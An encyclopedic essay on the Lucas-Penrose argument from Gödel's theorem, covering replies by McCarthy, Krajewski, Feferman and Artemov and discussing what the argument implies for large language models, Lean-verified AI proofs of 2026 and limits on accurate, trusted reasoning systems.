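John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and invented the programming language Lisp, reviewed *The Emperor's New Mind* for the American Mathematical Society. In a draft of the review, McCarthy (1990) says that a single line of Lisp can construct a system's Gödel sentence. He then imagines Penrose asking a program which logical system it uses, so that he can give it a true sentence it cannot prove, and the program offering to do the same for him.

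Penrose says that he doesn't use a fixed system, and the program replies that it can use any system he likes. It compares his challenge to a contest in which each side names a number, the larger number wins, and the program has to go first. It is also willing to add principles that express confidence in its current system, and to repeat this through the infinite ordinals. Penrose objects that no program can list all the ordinals this requires. The program replies that this doesn't matter, because it will use the next extension if Penrose supplies it along with the confidence that it is safe.

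A defender of Lucas could fairly point out that Gödel's theorem still applies to the program. If whatever it asserts without outside help forms a consistent formal system, there is a Gödel sentence that it will not assert. But Penrose is in the same position. He can go beyond the program only if he has good grounds for trusting the next system, and he has not explained where people get such grounds or why a program could not have them.

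McCarthy objects more broadly that Penrose imagines a computer as proving theorems from one fixed set of axioms. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, McCarthy (2006) says that a program that accepts Peano arithmetic (PA) as true can instead treat PA as an object, prove Gödel's theorem about it, and exhibit a true sentence that PA does not prove. Natarajan Shankar had already proved Gödel's theorem with an interactive theorem prover in 1986.

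McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, adds that people accept some mathematical principles on inconclusive evidence. His example is the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that mathematicians adopted without a proof. A program could accept Con(PA) in the same way and withdraw it if something went wrong. The program could be wrong, but so could people who accept Con(PA). According to McCarthy, Penrose later published a dialogue of his own in which the program loses.

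### Krajewski's inconsistency theorem

Critics usually say that Lucas has not proved his conclusion. Krajewski goes further and argues that anyone who applies Lucas's method systematically will contradict himself. Krajewski's theorem generalises a result that G. Lee Bowie published in 1982.

Suppose Lucas has a rule for answering mechanists. Given the program of any machine whose arithmetical output is consistent, the rule supplies a sentence that the machine does not produce. The sentence need not be a Gödel sentence or even true. Krajewski proves that if a computer could carry out the rule, the set of all the rule's answers is inconsistent.

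To prove this, suppose the set of answers is consistent. Since a computer can carry out the rule, some machine lists exactly these answers. This machine is consistent, so the rule's answer for it must be a sentence that is not on its list. But every answer the rule gives is on the list. This is a contradiction, so the set of answers is inconsistent.

Penrose claims to answer only sound machines, so Krajewski proves a second version of the result for that case, in which the answers include at least one false sentence.

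Lucas can avoid this result because he says he relies on ingenuity rather than a rule. Krajewski objects that this assumes a non-mechanical ability, which is what is in dispute. So the theorem defeats Lucas's method as a *proof* that minds are not machines. Krajewski acknowledges that it does not show that minds are machines. It also does not show that Lucas contradicted himself in the few cases he discussed.

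Lucas may trust a mechanist who wrongly says that a machine is consistent. If the machine is inconsistent, it proves its own Gödel sentence, so the sentence is false, and Lucas will have asserted a falsehood that simple arithmetic can refute. Feferman also points out that a consistent system can become inconsistent when its own consistency sentence is added, contrary to Penrose's claim. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, so is the system F that adds to PA the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". But adding Con(F), the sentence that F is consistent, produces a contradiction, because F contains PA and so Con(F) implies that PA is consistent. Feferman does not think such technical errors defeat Penrose's case by themselves, and Penrose accepted some of his corrections.

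### What arithmetic can verify about itself

In *Provability of Consistency* (November 2026), Artemov argues that PA can verify its own consistency, and that this "dismantles" the case made by Lucas and Penrose. He disputes the usual reading of Con(PA) as the statement that PA is consistent, but does not dispute Gödel's theorem.

Con(PA) is a single sentence stating that no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. Artemov replaces it with an infinite series of sentences: 0 does not code such a proof, 1 does not code such a proof, and so on. He describes a procedure that takes any number and constructs a PA proof of the corresponding sentence, and he shows that PA can prove the procedure always works.

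The procedure uses a limited notion of truth, because PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences but can define it for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Given a PA proof, the procedure finds a level high enough to cover every line. It then shows that the axioms used are true at that level and that each step preserves truth. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it cannot be the last line. More complicated proofs need higher levels, so no finite selection of PA's axioms is enough for every proof.

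PA therefore proves that every sentence in the series has a proof, but it does not prove Con(PA). To get from "each of these sentences is provable" to "all of them are true", PA would also have to prove that any sentence in the series is true if it is provable. Artemov prefers the series because PA's axioms hold not only for the ordinary numbers but also in structures with extra, infinitely large "numbers". In some of these structures, one of the extra elements behaves like the code of a proof of 0 = 1. No such element codes a real proof, so he regards Con(PA) as stronger than the claim that PA is consistent.

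Artemov's result also depends on an informal judgement. He describes a trivial procedure that Peano arithmetic (PA) can also verify. The procedure checks whether a given number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the check provides the required proof that it doesn't. If it does, PA is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including the required one. This trick would work just as well for an inconsistent system, so PA's verification is not by itself a reason to trust PA. Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring a genuine mathematical argument for consistency behind the formal procedure. He defends relying on this judgement by arguing that logicians use the same kind when they decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency.

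The result corrects the popular idea that a formal system can prove nothing of interest about its own consistency. It weakens Lucas's argument less, because he needs only one sentence that a person can rightly assert and the machine cannot prove. Con(PA), read as a statement about the ordinary natural numbers, is true exactly when PA is consistent. A person with good reason to think PA is consistent can therefore assert Con(PA), and PA still cannot prove it.

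## What does the argument imply about large language models?

The machines in Lucas's argument print the theorems of a formal system. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind current chatbots, is a neural network trained to predict text. It calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, a long list of numbers that normally stay the same while it answers.

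An LLM with fixed weights and a fixed source of random numbers is a computer program, and so a machine in Lucas's sense. But his argument also requires a formal system F, and it is not obvious what F would be for an LLM.

### A chatbot's answers

Suppose F contains everything the model asserts. LLMs contradict themselves, sometimes because a user rewords a question and sometimes because random sampling produces a different answer. This F is therefore inconsistent and proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so Gödel's theorem does not identify any sentence that F cannot prove.

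Lucas let his machines choose at random only among valid steps, such as adding one number or another to both sides of an equation. An LLM's random choices aren't limited to valid steps. The standard formula for the probabilities gives every token a nonzero chance. Unless the developers exclude unlikely tokens, as they often do, the model could produce any sentence that fits in a reply, and could produce its negation in another run.

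Lucas could call these contradictions malfunctions, as he did with human ones. But an LLM produces its contradictions by the same procedure as its correct answers, so it has no separate "normal" operation free of them. Lucas also considered an inconsistent machine that, whenever it has proved both a sentence and its negation, rejects the one with the longer proof. He thought this too arbitrary for a model of the mind, because the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and refuse it on another merely to avoid a contradiction. That is a reasonable complaint about some LLMs too, but it concerns how well they reason and does not show that there is a truth they cannot state.

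### Self-reference that nobody built in

In the same paper, Lucas suggested that Gödel's theorem marks a difference between conscious beings and objects. He wrote that a conscious being can reflect on its own performance, whereas a machine can take its performance into account only by gaining a new part, which makes it a different machine.

LLMs make this harder to believe. In his September 2026 essay, Aaronson points out that they can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people can, although nobody had to build self-reference into the networks, the hardware or the training. (He sets aside the instructions that tell a model its role, and the way a model's output becomes part of its next input.) They learned to do this through the same training that lets them discuss Pokémon. Aaronson compares this to the axioms of set theory, which can be used to prove theorems about set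 theory itself even though nobody added an axiom for that purpose.

An LLM that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake gains no new part either, because its program and weights stay the same and only its input text changes. This undermines Lucas's description of how machines reflect on themselves, but not his formal argument, because a Gödel sentence for the whole program would already cover the self-correction. Aaronson's conclusion is also limited to intelligent conversation. He leaves open whether consciousness depends on self-reference, or even on exotic physics, as Penrose believes.

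### Models that revise their answers

Many LLMs now draft an answer, check it and correct it before they reply. If the model has to reply within a time limit, a program can still list its final answers by running the model on one question after another. The situation is different if the model can go on revising forever.

Hartley Rogers's machine, with its provisional axioms, is of this kind. Lucas replied that the rules for choosing those axioms make the machine a formal system again. According to a footnote in his paper, this holds if a program could list the added axioms.

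A program can list every axiom that Rogers's machine ever adopts. But this list includes the ones the machine later drops, so the list may be inconsistent. Lucas would do better to consider only the axioms that the machine adopts and never drops, but there may be no program that lists those.

Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold both published work on such trial-and-error procedures in 1965. In these procedures, a machine may change each answer any finite number of times, and only its last answer counts. Suppose a machine starts by accepting, for every computer program, the sentence "this program never stops". It then runs all the programs, a few steps at a time, and withdraws the sentence about any program that stops. It eventually withdraws every false sentence and keeps every true one. Turing's work implies that no program can list exactly these true sentences. The machine is an ordinary program,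 but it does not produce such a list, because it never indicates which of the sentences it currently accepts are final.

This machine even settles on the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA). Consider a program that searches through PA's proofs and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program never stops, so the machine never withdraws the sentence "this program never stops". The same is true for every consistent formal system. This requires no insight, because the machine accepts every such sentence until something refutes it.

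Lucas could adapt his argument to this case. The language of arithmetic can define the set of sentences that a trial-and-error machine finally keeps, even if no program can list them. Gödel's construction gives a sentence D that is true if and only if the machine does not finally keep D. If the machine finally kept D, D would be false, so a machine that finally keeps only truths does not keep D, and D is true. Someone who knew that the machine would end up with only truths could therefore assert D. But knowing this is even harder than knowing that PA is consistent, because nobody can ever inspect the machine's final list.

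Trial-and-error machines, which are ordinary programs that keep revising their answers, are also a problem for Penrose. Even if no program could list the mathematical truths that people would accept after unlimited time for correction, this would not show that their brains do anything non-computable, because a trial-and-error machine can settle on a set of truths that no program can list.

### Models whose proofs Lean checks

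An LLM can also write its proofs for the proof assistant Lean. The model may contradict itself freely while it searches for a proof. Its random choices then affect only which proofs it tries, which is the use of randomness that Lucas allowed. If the model adds no axioms of its own, everything that Lean correctly accepts is a theorem of one fixed system, L.

Gödel's theorem applies to L, the formal system used by the proof assistant Lean. If L is consistent, neither an LLM, however capable, nor a human mathematician can give Lean a valid proof of L's Gödel sentence, G(L), from L's axioms. A person who asserts G(L) anyway relies on a belief that L is consistent, and an LLM can assert G(L) outside Lean for the same reason.

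The most famous result of this kind is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's LLM, Claude, and released on 20 November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It is roughly the claim that the number of primes up to n differs from a standard estimate by not much more than the square root of n. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. He also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

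The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after several independent checkers had accepted it. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but the formal proof assumes set theory. Gödel's second theorem explains why some such assumption is necessary. People who check an AI system's proofs therefore have to trust axioms they cannot prove, just as they do when they check each other's.

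### What the proofs of 2026 tell against

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI tried the model on roughly 4,000 problems and divided the resulting papers into 372 groups. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

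Only some of these results have a Lean proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that around 45% of the papers have Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code. On 20 November, Aaronson wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate.

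In principle, a program could always have found these proofs, because a program that goes through all possible proofs in L in order of length will eventually reach every proof that exists. For an interesting theorem, this would take far too long to be useful, so it was reasonable to suspect that people find proofs by some kind of insight that no practical program could match. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that many people expected the Riemann hypothesis to require a deep new insight. Five weeks before the proof appeared, the mathematician Terence Tao still thought the problem needed something beyond current AI.

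Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, thinks brute force could not have solved such problems. She describes AI systems that propose a strategy, divide the problem into smaller claims and abandon dead ends, much as a research team does. Whichever description is right, computers did much of the work of discovery.

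The language models did not do all of the work. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have succeeded alone. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Someone who believes in non-computable insight could still say that Alpöge supplied it.

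This is harder to say of the OpenAI results that followed a single prompt. The model may well have got its methods, and perhaps the insight too, from the mathematicians whose work it learned from, but the trained model is a program, and it proved theorems that those mathematicians had not. If a program can learn an insight from text and use it on new problems, then that insight is not beyond programs. The proofs of 2026 are therefore strong evidence against the idea that mathematical discovery needs non-computable insight.

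The theorems that large language models prove in Lean are not evidence against Lucas's claim about Gödel sentences, because they are all provable in Lean's formal system, L, and his claim is about a sentence that L cannot prove. Penrose can classify all these results as "artificial cleverness".

### Does a proof have to be understood?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede object to calling the Riemann result a proof. They argue that a proof must be something people can understand and share, and must give them insight. They think proofs are special because mathematicians can in principle go through them themselves instead of taking anyone's word for the result. No human has read all 17 million lines of this one. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

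This is a loss for mathematicians, who often care more about why a theorem is true than whether it is. But it is no reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis or to deny that a computer helped establish it. It also doesn't show that Claude lacked understanding, since a human genius could write a proof that nobody else can follow.

People may come to understand the proof in time. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein has used Claude and other LLMs to draft a 265-page guide, although it still relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove outright. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

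### Accurate, trusted and human-level

One recent theorem does seem to give people an advantage over every AI system of a certain kind, LLMs included. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider systems that may answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
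- A group of people *trust* a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system has all three properties. Their main example is the task of judging whether a computer program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. In the simplest case, the AI system A makes no random choices and always finishes. Now write a program Q that works as follows:

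1. Q runs A on Q's own code.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", Q goes into an endless loop.
3. If A gives any other answer, or abstains, Q stops.

If A answered "well-behaved", Q would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer, so Q always reaches step 3 and stops. This makes Q well-behaved, so "not well-behaved" would also be false, and A has to abstain. But people who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that Q stops. They have solved a problem that A cannot, so A is not human-level.

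A more elaborate program, which examines a record of one of A's runs, extends the result to systems that choose at random. An accurate A has no chance of declaring this program well-behaved. An ordinary chatbot is not accurate in this sense, because an accurate system must have no chance of giving a false answer. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore prove a similar result for systems that always finish and are only roughly calibrated, meaning that their probability of answering "halts" is within 0.25 of the actual probability that the program halts. Such a system must abstain on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

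The proof is correct, but it does not distinguish people from machines. The people who solve the problem assume that A is accurate. A second program, B, could start from the same assumption and print the same proof. Another program like Q defeats B, but A could handle that one if its programmers let it assume that B is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan note that retraining A to handle Q produces a new system, with a new program that defeats it.

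A is in the same position as Lucas with Whiteley's sentence. A cannot give the correct answer, because the answer would become incorrect if A gave it, though anyone else can give it. By the same test, Lucas would also fall short of human-level reasoning.

The people who trust A could also be wrong. If A is inaccurate and declares Q well-behaved, then Q loops forever, and their proof that Q stops rests on the false premise that A is accurate. This is the consistency objection again, with trust in A in place of confidence that a formal system is consistent.

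Panigrahy and Sharan do not draw Lucas's conclusion. They say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every AI system, and they accept that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. But their theorem means that if engineers rightly trust an AI system never to make a mistake when checking programs, there will be some programs that the engineers can prove safe but the system cannot approve.
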